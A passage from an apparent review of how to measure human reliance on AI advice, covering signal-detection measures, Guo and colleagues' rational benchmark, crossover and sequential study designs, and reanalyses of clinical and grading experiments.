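In the used-car experiment, the average follow rates imply that sensitivity was 0.31 with the plain display and 0.38 with the fullest one. The criterion changed much more, from −0.31 to −0.56, so the extra information mainly made people more willing to accept advice.

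Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets of yes/no decisions, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. When people disagreed with the AI, they took its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages imply a sensitivity of only 0.43, meaning people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a criterion of 0.63, meaning they were reluctant to take either. Applied to the same averages, the formulas for deference and discernment attribute about half of the gain to each, but this is only a rough estimate because the tasks differ so much.

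As an alternative to giving people AI advice, the paper proposes that a person and an AI decide separately and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. This was more accurate than giving advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Berger and colleagues conclude that people who receive advice can't tell right advice from wrong well enough and also don't use it enough. Their figures suggest that underuse matters more for this comparison. The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of cases when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which implies a sensitivity of 0.48, barely higher than that of people who saw the advice. They did better mainly because they sided with the AI far more often, and it was usually right.

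Whether a reviewer needs more sensitivity or a different criterion depends on the task. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Berger and colleagues calculate that people could have matched the tie-break arrangement there just by accepting more advice. For book reviews, where people scored 88% and the AI 84%, matching it would have required a large increase in sensitivity.

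The best criterion also depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats the AI's errors as the signal, so a hit is an error corrected and a false alarm is a true statement changed. The ideal reviewer rejects a statement when the evidence is at least β times as likely if the statement is wrong as if it is right, where

β = (chance that a statement is right ÷ chance that it is wrong) × (what is at stake when it is right ÷ what is at stake when it is wrong).

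The stakes when a statement is right are the benefit of leaving it alone plus the harm of changing it. When it is wrong, they are the benefit of correcting it plus the harm of missing it. If one statement in five is wrong and the stakes are equal, β is 4, so the reviewer should leave a statement alone unless the evidence against it is fairly strong. If the stakes are twelve times higher when a statement is wrong, β falls to one third, and the reviewer should reject some statements that are probably right. On this view, over-reliance means setting the threshold for rejection too high for the stakes, and even a reviewer with excellent sensitivity can over-rely on an AI.

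A warning to "be more careful" might only move the threshold. Raising sensitivity requires better evidence or more skill at using it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a paper on what makes oversight effective, lists things that can stop people from noticing relevant cues, including badly designed interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training.

### Comparing a reviewer with an ideal one

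Neither sensitivity nor the gain from discernment shows how well anyone could have done with the same information. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing real reviewers with an ideal one.

The usual definitions of relying too much or too little on an AI can contradict each other. In the first invented example, the reviewer scored 80% on 100 cases while the AI alone scored 85%, which suggests that the reviewer should have relied on the AI more. But 11 of the reviewer's 20 wrong final answers were wrong AI answers that the reviewer accepted, which suggests relying on it less. Counting how often the reviewer accepted wrong AI answers and rejected correct ones can't settle whether the reviewer should rely on the AI more or less.

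To see how their method works, suppose the 200 questions for A and B are about scans. Of the 80 disagreements, 50 involve sharp scans and 30 involve blurred ones. The AI is right in all 50 over sharp scans. Of the 30 over blurred scans, the AI is right in 10 and the reviewer in 20.

Guo and colleagues first calculate the *rational baseline*, the score from always following whichever party is more accurate overall. Here that means accepting every AI answer, which scores 80%.

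The *rational benchmark* is the accuracy of an ideal reviewer who sees the case, the initial answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each answer is right in cases of that kind, and chooses the one more likely to be right. This reviewer follows the AI on sharp scans and keeps the initial answer on blurred ones. Including the 100 cases where both answers were right, the reviewer gets 100 + 50 + 20 = 170 cases right, or 85%. The ideal reviewer switches in 50 of the 80 disagreements, so the appropriate level of reliance is 62.5%. A and B switch in only 50% of them, which Guo and colleagues would call under-reliance.

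The third calculation limits the ideal reviewer to the real reviewer's switch rate. With only 40 switches, the ideal reviewer does best by using them all on sharp scans, which gives 100 + 40 + 20 = 160 right answers, or 80%. The drop from 85% to 80% is the *reliance loss*, the accuracy lost by switching too rarely or too often. The remaining drop to the real reviewer's score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from switching in the wrong cases.

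| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | 80% | 80% |
| Rational benchmark | 85% | 85% |
| Best score at the reviewer's own switch rate | 80% | 80% |
| Actual score | 70% | 75% |
| Reliance loss | 5 points | 5 points |
| Discrimination loss | 10 points | 5 points |

Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is five points here. B's two losses are both 1 on this scale, and A's discrimination loss is 2. This makes tasks easier to compare, but it can make small losses look large when an ideal reviewer could barely improve on the better party.

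Measuring losses in accuracy, or in whatever reward the task offers, also avoids exaggerating harmless differences. If the reviewer and the AI are equally likely to be right in every disagreement, the expected score is the same at every switch rate, even one far from the "appropriate" rate.

The benchmark can be hard to estimate. Sharp and blurred scans form two large groups, so a researcher can count how often the AI is right in each. Hotel reviews are all different, and if every review is its own group, the data contain only one correct answer per group. The benchmark then assumes an ideal reviewer who sides with whoever was right each time. If each scan were treated as its own group, the ideal reviewer would get 180 answers right, or 90%, and the reliance loss would double to ten points. This is overfitting, because the benchmark reflects the particular answers in the data, which no reviewer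 could have known in advance.

Guo and colleagues treat the overfitted figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, find the better party in each group, and check the result on held-out data. Finer groups bring the estimate closer to the true benchmark but reintroduce some overfitting. Their main analyses use the upper bound, and an appendix repeats them with grouped cases.

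The framework also doesn't suit numerical estimates or edited text, because it allows only a choice between the reviewer's answer and the AI's. Discrimination loss combines two failures, misjudging the AI and misjudging oneself, which might need different remedies.

### Three older experiments reanalysed

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but adding explanations of the AI's answers did not significantly improve the results further. These improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much.

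Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal reviewer would have, but they find that this reduced performance very little. Most of the loss came from poor discrimination, because participants accepted the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Persuading them to trust the AI somewhat less would therefore have done little good, and they instead needed help recognising which answers to distrust.

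This result deserves some caution because the overfitted benchmark represents a reviewer who in effect has the answer key, and almost anyone would discriminate poorly by comparison. But the same pattern appears in the appendix with the stricter benchmark, so overfitting probably doesn't explain it. It is less clear how much of the discrimination loss a real person could have avoided.

Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Berger and colleagues took their hotel-review data from the same experiment. Accuracy improved as participants received more help from the AI. In the reanalysis, almost every group that saw the AI's answers scored below the rational baseline, and even the ideal reviewer scored only slightly above it. Unaided people were close to guessing, so their answers added almost nothing to the AI's. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment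 was poorly suited to studying complementarity.

Guo and colleagues also compare participants who learned the AI's accuracy with participants who saw a heatmap of influential words. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but the group that knew the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the AI's judgment was better than their own. It isn't obvious how one figure for the whole system could help people recognise this in individual reviews.

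In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, giving both a probability and a yes/no answer. Guo and colleagues find that people did better with probabilities. Part of that advantage comes from the scoring rule, which is 1 minus the squared difference between the answer and the outcome. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.75, while yes/no answers reach that score only if 75% of them are right. The comparison with unaided predictions is more informative. AI assistance improved people's probabilities but left their yes/no answers about as good as before, so the improvement would not have shown up in a study that recorded only yes/no answers.

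The reanalysis also compares people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction with people who saw it from the start. The main text reports a smaller reliance loss and a slightly larger discrimination loss for those who answered first, but the appendix reports the opposite difference in reliance loss, so this finding is best set aside.

### Is it a mistake to follow wrong advice?

Over-reliance is usually defined as accepting a wrong AI answer, even when there were good reasons to accept it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this "outcome-graded" reliance and argues against it. Fok and Weld ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. They also imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the definition requires the loan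 officer to accept the prediction in one case and reject it in the other, with no way to tell the two apart.

Some researchers prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, under which people should follow the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, an unsure person should follow the AI, and doing so remains appropriate even if the AI is wrong.

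How well a person can judge whether the AI is right depends on what they know. The AI's track record alone can justify following it every time, but that policy can never outperform the better of the person and the AI. Knowing in which cases the AI tends to fail can help more. Experienced photographers, for example, let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. Similarly, someone who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its positive results and check only the negative ones. Fok and Weld think explanations seldom add much unless they let people verify the answer directly, as a highlighted route through a maze does.

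Another of their examples shows that people with similar outcome-graded scores can perform very differently. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but both can always tell when it is right. They accept its right answers and otherwise decide for themselves, so both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, yet Avery gets 82% of the images right and Blake 55%.

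Raees and Papangelis take the opposing view that following a good AI isn't enough. They adopt a definition in which appropriate reliance means being able to tell right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. They argue that people who accept all of an accurate system's advice may perform well but are merely complying. Under the strategy-graded standard, that compliance is fully appropriate if the AI is better than the person and the person can't spot its errors.

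The better standard depends on what is being judged. For a physician who accepted a wrong report, it seems fairer to ask what the evidence supported at the time. For a hospital deciding whether review protects its patients, the number of wrong reports that got through matters, however reasonable each acceptance was. A reviewer who accepts everything from a 99.999% accurate AI is behaving sensibly but catches none of its errors, so the hospital can't count that reviewer as a safeguard even though the reviewer isn't to blame.

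The objection about identical loans is also much weaker when researchers compare rates over many cases. If right and wrong predictions look exactly alike, a reviewer will switch equally often for both, and the gain from discernment will be about zero. That result is accurate, because the reviewer had no way to tell them apart. It is unfair only if someone treats it as proof of carelessness. A benchmark like that of Guo and colleagues can show whether a more careful reviewer could have done better.

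The strategy-graded standard is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify which evidence counts. A radiologist who never opened the scan could say that the AI's track record was the only evidence available and that it favoured accepting the report. To rule out this defence, the standard has to include the evidence the radiologist should have examined. The rational benchmark does this by giving the ideal reviewer the whole case, but it also assumes the reviewer can draw every useful inference from it, which is too much to expect of a radiologist.

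## Whether the AI caused the change: second looks, first answers and control groups

The measures described so far treat every change from the initial to the final answer as a response to the AI. But a reviewer who sees the AI's output also gets more time, another look at the case and an invitation to reconsider, and any of these could change the answer. To find out how much the AI contributed, researchers need to know what the reviewer would have done with the same second chance but no advice.

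### What else could change an answer

A second look may be enough to change a decision, even without an AI. A radiologist who goes back to a scan can notice a shadow they missed the first time. It is less clear that second looks help on balance. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students gave a diagnosis, did an exercise that made them think of alternatives, and then gave a final diagnosis. They kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. When they changed it, they were about as likely to drop a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

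Experts might do better, since they have more knowledge to draw on when they reread a case. But people can change their minds very often without advice. Physicians in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* changed their initial diagnosis 50% of the time when they received diagnostic suggestions and 46.9% of the time when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the second figure, a researcher might have credited the suggestions with all of the changes.

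Reviewers can also get better at the task during the study. If they answer each case alone and then with the AI before starting the next, practice improves both answers on later cases and mostly doesn't change the gap between them. If they answer every case alone and then go through all of them again with the AI, any improvement from practice in the first round adds to the AI's apparent benefit.

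Reviewers may change their answers simply because they are offered the chance. When they are shown a different answer and asked whether they want to change theirs, they get a fairly strong hint about what the experimenter expects. Reviewers who know that the AI will help them later may also put less effort into their first answer, which makes the AI look more useful than it is.

Finally, looking only at cases that the reviewer first got wrong can make AI advice seem more helpful than it was. Suppose a reviewer has a 70% chance of getting each of 100 cases right on every attempt, regardless of earlier answers, and gets 30 wrong the first time. On a second attempt without advice, about 21 of those 30 will come out right, as if the reviewer had corrected 70% of the errors. But about 21 of the 70 right answers will become wrong, so the total will still be about 70. Real reviewers remember their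 first answers, so the effect is usually much smaller. Still, relative AI reliance, the share of correctable errors that the reviewer corrects, includes some of these lucky second attempts, which is another reason to report it alongside relative self-reliance.

### Reading the same scans twice

Radiology researchers faced this problem well before the current wave of AI, because they had to test software that marks suspicious spots on scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first issued guidance on such tests in 2012. The current version, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), isn't binding, but it clearly describes the main designs and their weaknesses.

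For software that radiologists will consult after their own reading, the FDA's guidance describes a sequential design, in which they read each case without the software and then immediately again with it. The FDA warns that the measured benefit may come partly from the extra time spent on each case. It also warns that readers may "undercall" the unaided reading, reporting too little because a second reading will follow.

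As a remedy, it suggests picking some cases at random for an unaided reading only, and not telling the radiologist which ones until they have committed to an answer. This gives readers a reason to take every first reading seriously. The random selection differs between readers, so each case still gets an aided reading from someone. This addresses undercalling but not the extra time. Measuring the effect of that time would require giving the radiologist a second unaided reading in those cases.

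For software whose marks are available from the start, the guidance describes a crossover design. Radiologists read half the cases with the software and half without it. After a washout period, a break long enough for them to forget the scans, they read all the cases again with the conditions reversed.

The reversal cancels out any change in the radiologists' accuracy between the two sessions, such as from practice or tiredness. If that change is d and the software's effect on accuracy is e, the aided score exceeds the unaided score by e + d for cases read with the software in the second session, and by e − d for cases read with it in the first. The average of the two differences is e.

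This works only if the radiologists have forgotten the cases. Someone who remembers the software's marks from the first session will do better in the "unaided" second one, which makes the software look less useful. The FDA recommends a washout period of at least four weeks between sessions and asks for evidence to support any other interval. Researchers often use shorter ones. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* found that 12 studies, or 41% of those it covered, used a crossover design, with the shortest washout period lasting two to six hours and the longest two months. The review cites a recommendation of at least two weeks but warns that a clinician's diagnostic criteria can change during very long gaps.

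Forgetting the cases may not be enough either, because a physician can forget a patient and still keep a new habit of considering more possibilities. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, each physician worked through two scenarios, one with suggestions and one without. They changed their diagnoses more often if the suggestions came in the first scenario, which, according to the paper, suggests that the effect carried over into the next case.

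*A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, on prostate cancer, is a simple example of a crossover. Each of 16 readers read 30 cases, half with the AI and half without, then swapped the conditions four weeks later. By contrast, the three radiologists in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* always read with the software first, then without it after a washout of at least two weeks. Their comparison therefore measures e − d, so any improvement with practice would hide part of the software's benefit.

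*Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* combines the two approaches. Six radiologists read chest X-rays without software and then with it, and did the same a month later with a different version. The comparison between versions is fairly reliable, because the researchers randomised their order and each followed an unaided reading. The comparison between aided and unaided reading is less reliable, because the aided reading always came second.

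*What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection* (Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues, 2010) describes the crossover as the design that researchers consider most valid, and the sequential design as quicker and cheaper but possibly biased. The two designs have tended to give similar estimates when run with the same radiologists and scans, so the bias may often be small. In a crossover, a radiologist may also read the same scan differently a month later regardless of the AI, which adds noise and means that a changed answer is not good evidence of a switch. A sequential design with a second-look group, whose members may revise their answers without seeing any AI output, seems the better choice for counting switches.

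### Forty cases, twice in one day

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used neither a washout nor a second-look group. In the study, 42 orthopaedic physicians in China, 27 of intermediate rank and 15 senior, worked alone to diagnose 40 written cases, each describing a different rare disease. Later the same day, they diagnosed all 40 again with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. For each case, the model gave one main diagnosis, five alternatives and a brief rationale. Its main diagnosis was right in 36 of the 40 cases.

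| | Alone | With the AI's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate physicians | 42.2% | 68.8% |
| Senior physicians | 58.7% | 83.3% |

Every physician improved, by 17.5 to 35 percentage points. Of the 1,680 pairs of answers, 808 were right both times, 437 were wrong both times, 435 went from wrong to right, and none went from right to wrong.

The AI very likely produced most of this gain. A physician who can't think of a rare disease on a first look probably won't think of it on a second, and if the physicians had only been reconsidering their answers, some of their changes should have been for the worse, as happened with the medical students. But this argument rests on plausibility. Nobody diagnosed the cases twice without the AI, so the study can't show whether second looks, practice and low effort in the first round account for two points of the gain or ten. Li and colleagues acknowledge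 that the improvement may overstate the AI's contribution and call the work an exploratory proof of concept.

The study also measured the gain against what physicians could remember, because they could not consult textbooks, guidelines or the internet in either round. A doctor who suspects a rare disease would normally look things up, so the AI's advantage over an ordinary search could be much smaller.

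No physician gave up a right answer, but this is weak evidence that the AI did no harm, because the physicians had few opportunities to do so. The AI was wrong in only four cases, and in all four most physicians in both groups had started out wrong as well. At most 80 of the 1,680 pairs could therefore have involved a right diagnosis followed by wrong advice, and the true number may be far lower. The study provides very little evidence about whether these physicians would catch the AI's mistakes.

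The physicians also left a lot of good advice unused. At least 269 of the 437 uncorrected errors occurred in cases where the AI's main diagnosis was right, even assuming that every answer in the four cases it got wrong ended up wrong. Anyone who always copied the AI's main diagnosis would have scored 90%, above the average of either group. In one case, asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, the AI's main diagnosis was wrong but its five alternatives included the right answer, and most senior physicians ended up right.

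The researchers could have improved the study with few extra resources by randomly assigning half of the physicians to do the second round without the AI. If those physicians had improved by 3 points and the others by 26, the best estimate of the AI's effect would have been 23 points.

### When answering first changes the review

A second-look group controls for the effect of looking at a case again, but not for any effect that giving a first answer has on how people use the AI. Someone who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it, or may have thought about the case hard enough to judge the advice properly. Either way, the results of a sequential study might not apply to concurrent work, where people see the AI's output from the start.

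*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two arrangements with veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. The radiologists decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's confidence and flags from the start, while eight had to record their own answers before seeing the AI's.

Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its output from the start and on 89% when they saw it only after giving a first answer. These figures are high mainly because most findings are absent. The AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who left every box at its default of "no" would also have matched it 89% of the time. On the flagged findings, which are more informative, radiologists who saw the output from the start marked 71% as present, compared with 65% for those who answered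 first.

The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so Fogliato and colleagues could compare findings just above and below that threshold. The AI's evidence for a finding is almost the same at 59% as at 61%, so a sharp jump in how often radiologists reported findings at the threshold would suggest that they were responding to the flag itself. The researchers estimated a jump of 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the flags from the start and 11 points for those who answered before seeing them.

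Radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. For findings on which experts usually agree, they were less accurate than the other group when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and more accurate when it was wrong (66% against 62%). They seem to have relied on the AI less in both cases, without getting better at telling when to rely on it. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 90% and 91%, and both groups were less accurate than the AI (94%). Both groups took an average of about 190 seconds per X-ray.

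With 19 people, these differences are uncertain, and earlier studies disagree. Fogliato and colleagues report that one experiment found that people who answered first relied less on wrong advice, one found a marginal gain in accuracy, and their own 2021 experiment on predicting rearrest found no difference. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the 2021 experiment and got inconsistent results on whether answering first made a difference.

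### A heart-sound AI that gradually failed

If answering first makes people more independent, it should help most when the AI stops working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors.

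Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each one as normal or abnormal. With each recording, they saw a visual display of the sound and a recommendation from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had actually set the recommendations by hand. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the display from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

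Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The others had to classify the sound and rate their confidence before seeing the recommendation, and could then revise both. Psychologists call this requirement cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case before they can rely on the recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help participants override wrong recommendations.

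| Block | AI's accuracy | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | Higher than the AI's, lower than unaided |
| 3 | 50% | Higher than the AI's, lower than unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3% overall: 64.6% with the AI first, 52.1% with own answer first |

The unaided figures come from the initial answers of the group that classified first, and they did not fall significantly over the four blocks. The participants could therefore still do the task at the end, so the decline in their final accuracy reflects the AI's influence more than tiredness. No block showed complementarity. In the first block, the participants did worse than the AI alone, and in the other three they did worse than they would have done without it.

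Because the AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, final accuracy in that block equals the catch rate. Participants who saw the recommendation first rejected 65% of the wrong recommendations. Those who had already given their own answer rejected 52%, about the same as chance.

The researchers had predicted the opposite, and the change in the gap between the groups across the blocks was statistically significant. The trial gives much better grounds for doubting that a compulsory first answer is a dependable safeguard than for concluding that answering first is harmful. Scores in the last block varied widely, and the reported standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points for the 12.5-point difference. The mismatched displays may also have affected the two groups differently.

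Few participants realised that the AI had become less reliable, even after ten cases in a row in which every recommendation was wrong. After the experiment, six of the 48 (12.5%), three in each group, mentioned the decline unprompted. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline: 10 of the 24 who saw the AI first and 8 of the 24 who answered first.

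Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants who classified first also became less confident in their initial answers, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. That would explain why answering first protected them so little, since a first answer helps only if the person is willing to keep it.

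The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, kept nearly all of their first answers. The main reason may be that they were specialists doing their normal work, while almost half of the heart-sound participants reported no professional experience. The heart-sound task also made people classify every recording again after seeing the advice, which may have encouraged them to reconsider. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, so it isn't safe to assume that a sequential study either understates or overstates how much people rely on an AI that is visible from the start.

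Real malfunctions may also look different from those in the study. The AI's reliability only ever fell, quickly and in the same order for everyone, and the participants had no patient to examine. A fault that affects only one type of patient would probably be even harder to notice.

### What each control isolates

A second-look group, whose members can revise their answers without seeing the AI's advice, separates the effect of the advice from that of a second chance. The comparison works only if both groups are otherwise treated the same, including the time allowed, the wording of the invitation to revise and any reward for accuracy. Researchers should also compare corrections and new errors separately. If people with advice correct 30 errors and introduce 10, while people without it correct 8 and introduce 8, the advice leads to 22 more corrections and 2 more new errors, a net gain of 20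 correct answers.

Randomly assigning people to answer before or after they see the AI's output isolates the effect of committing to an answer first, as in the heart-sound trial. The comparison uses final answers because people who see the AI's output first have no initial answer.

Neither control shows whether reviewers respond to the quality of the advice. The usual test compares how often they switch when the AI is right and when it is wrong, but those are different cases. Suppose a dermatologist accepts almost any suggestion about rare conditions and ignores almost any about common ones. If the AI is better at rare conditions, the dermatologist will switch more often when it is right, and will seem discerning without having judged the suggestions. Randomising whether the advice is correct solves this problem, because for each case some reviewers see a right answer and others a wrong one.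 Any difference in switching must then come from the advice.

Randomising the advice in this way makes a study less realistic, because researchers have to make up some of the wrong answers, and an invented mistake on an easy case may be far more obvious than any the AI would make. In the heart-sound trial, researchers set the recommendations by hand but didn't randomise them, so everyone got the same wrong advice about the same recordings.

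*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people treat the same advice differently when they are told it came from a person rather than an algorithm. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which were right, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which the researchers randomly attributed to a colleague or an algorithm. The suggested grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers that deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and others saw one with a single right answer that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. Teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

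When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an algorithm. Their grades were on average about 1.6 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.4 for teachers who thought a colleague had given it. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subject and county, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the gap for teachers who thought the grade was a colleague's. The unadjusted difference is only 0.20 points, or about 14%, so the 22% figure depends somewhat on the adjustment. When the suggested grade was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference, but the confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

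The strength of the design is that the exercise, the list and the number 5 were identical under both labels, so the quality of the advice can't explain the difference. But no group graded the exercise without a suggestion. Teachers left much of the three-point error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it, and without that comparison the experiment can't show how much of this came from seeing a suggested grade at all.

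The paper's explanation is less well supported than its main result. It attributes most of the effect to teachers seeing the algorithm as more competent when it was harsh. But teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both situations. They also gave these ratings after choosing their grade, so some may have been justifying that choice. In October 2025 the same researchers registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, whose planned outcomes include separate measures of how often teachers accept good and bad AI advice. The first experiment couldn't measure acceptance of good advice because all of its advice was bad.

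### Analysing paired answers

The analysis of a sequential study should keep each reviewer's two answers to a case together. For one reviewer, the standard method is McNemar's test, which ignores the cases where nothing changed and asks whether corrections outnumber new errors by more than chance would allow:

test statistic = (corrections − new errors)² ÷ (corrections + new errors).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the earlier example with 200 yes/no questions, Reviewer A made 30 corrections and 10 new errors, which gives a test value of 10. Reviewer B made 35 corrections and 5 new errors, which gives 22.5. Both gains are significant, although A showed no discernment. The test shows only that accuracy changed, not why.

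The same formula can compare a reviewer's final answers with the AI's. B was right and the AI wrong in 15 cases, while the AI was right and B wrong in 25, so the statistic is 2.5. B's shortfall against the AI could plausibly be due to chance.

When a study has several reviewers, pooling all their pairs and running McNemar's test on the total is a mistake because the pairs are not independent. The 1,680 pairs in the orthopaedics study come from only 42 physicians and 40 cases. Physicians who do well on one case tend to do well on others, and a hard case is hard for nearly everyone, so the pairs carry much less information than 1,680 independent pairs would.

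One remedy is to calculate each physician's accuracy before and after and run a paired t-test on the 42 differences. Li and colleagues did this separately for the two ranks of physician. The test accounts for variation between physicians but treats the 40 cases as fixed, so the result applies to other physicians diagnosing the same 40 diseases. A different set of diseases might have given a different result.

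A mixed-effects model allows for both kinds of variation. In its simplest form,

log-odds of a right answer = average + effect of the AI + reviewer's skill + ease of the case,

where the model treats the reviewers and the cases as samples from larger populations. Li and colleagues used a model of this type as their main analysis, with an extra term for each combination of physician and case, and found a highly significant improvement with the AI.

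Their model also shows how these methods can go wrong. It assumes that the AI shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every case for a given seniority group, although the AI was right about 36 diseases and wrong about 4. Letting the effect vary between cases would be more realistic and would probably widen the uncertainty. The estimates were also unstable. Taken literally, the estimated variation between cases means that the odds of a right answer are about seven billion times higher for a case one standard deviation easier than average than for an average case. Models can produce such numbers when the data are very one-sided, and here no answer went from right to wrong. Whether seniority changed the benefit remains unclear, because two statistical programs gave P values of 0.10 and 0.72. The improvement itself is clear, since all 42 physicians did better the second time.

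The heart-sound trial's statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between recordings. This matters little for comparing the two groups, since they heard the same recordings, but more for comparing the blocks, since each had its own ten. The researchers did pilot the recordings for similar difficulty.

The FDA recommends confidence intervals that account for variation between readers and between cases and, where appropriate, for uncertainty in the reference answers. Most studies have too few readers to estimate the variation between readers well. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of how such studies report their data, found that the median number of readers was six and that 69% of the studies had fewer than ten.

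If a study has a second-look group, the analysis should test the difference between the two groups' gains directly. Suppose people with advice gain 6 points and people without it gain 3, each with a standard error of 2. The difference is 3 points with a standard error of about 2.8, so the study hasn't shown that the advice had any effect, even though the first gain is statistically significant and the second isn't.

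## Experiments that record answers before and after the AI is seen

Many experiments record both an initial and a final answer, but few include a comparison group that reconsiders its answers without seeing the AI's output. Accuracy usually rises after people see the output. What a study can show about their judgment depends mostly on how often the AI was wrong.

### A patient with chest pain

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain, and the results of an ECG (heart tracing). The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment. They could consult any reference except an AI language model. After each answer, they received help from GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, and could then change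 their answer. For the first two questions, everyone read the same prepared response, and for the last two, they asked the model their own questions.

Half of the physicians saw a white man as the patient, and their accuracy rose from 47% to 65%. The other half saw a Black woman with the same script, and their accuracy rose from 63% to 80%. Only the patient was randomised, which supports the finding that the advice helped about equally with both patients. Every physician received the advice, so there was no comparison group that revised without it.

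Many of the gains came from the triage question. Only 12% of physicians initially chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% wanted the patient to come back in a week. Because so few physicians started with the right answer, the advice could do little harm on this question.

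Goh and colleagues also don't describe any question where the prepared advice was wrong. They gave GPT-4 the case repeatedly until August 2023, and its suggested answers stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows that these physicians were willing to change their minds, but not whether they would have rejected wrong advice.

By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test for the same case. Most of the physicians had initially chosen that test, so this version would have confirmed their mistake, and much of the gain on the triage question might have disappeared.

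The physicians also had to read the ECG themselves, while GPT-4 received a written summary that stated the abnormal finding. Some physicians may have changed their answers because GPT-4's response drew attention to a finding they had missed. Goh and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the benefit, because the finding would not have moved the patient into a different risk category. The physicians knew the study was about how AI advice influences decisions, and a researcher watched them on a video call, which may have made them more willing to revise their answers.

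A study can ensure that every participant starts with a correct answer that they could abandon after seeing the AI's. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the last question for each of 420 participants was the one they had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence. The assistant always told them that a different answer was correct. Their initial confidence on that question averaged 95%, so switching would be strong evidence of deference.

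### Cross-examining a chatbot

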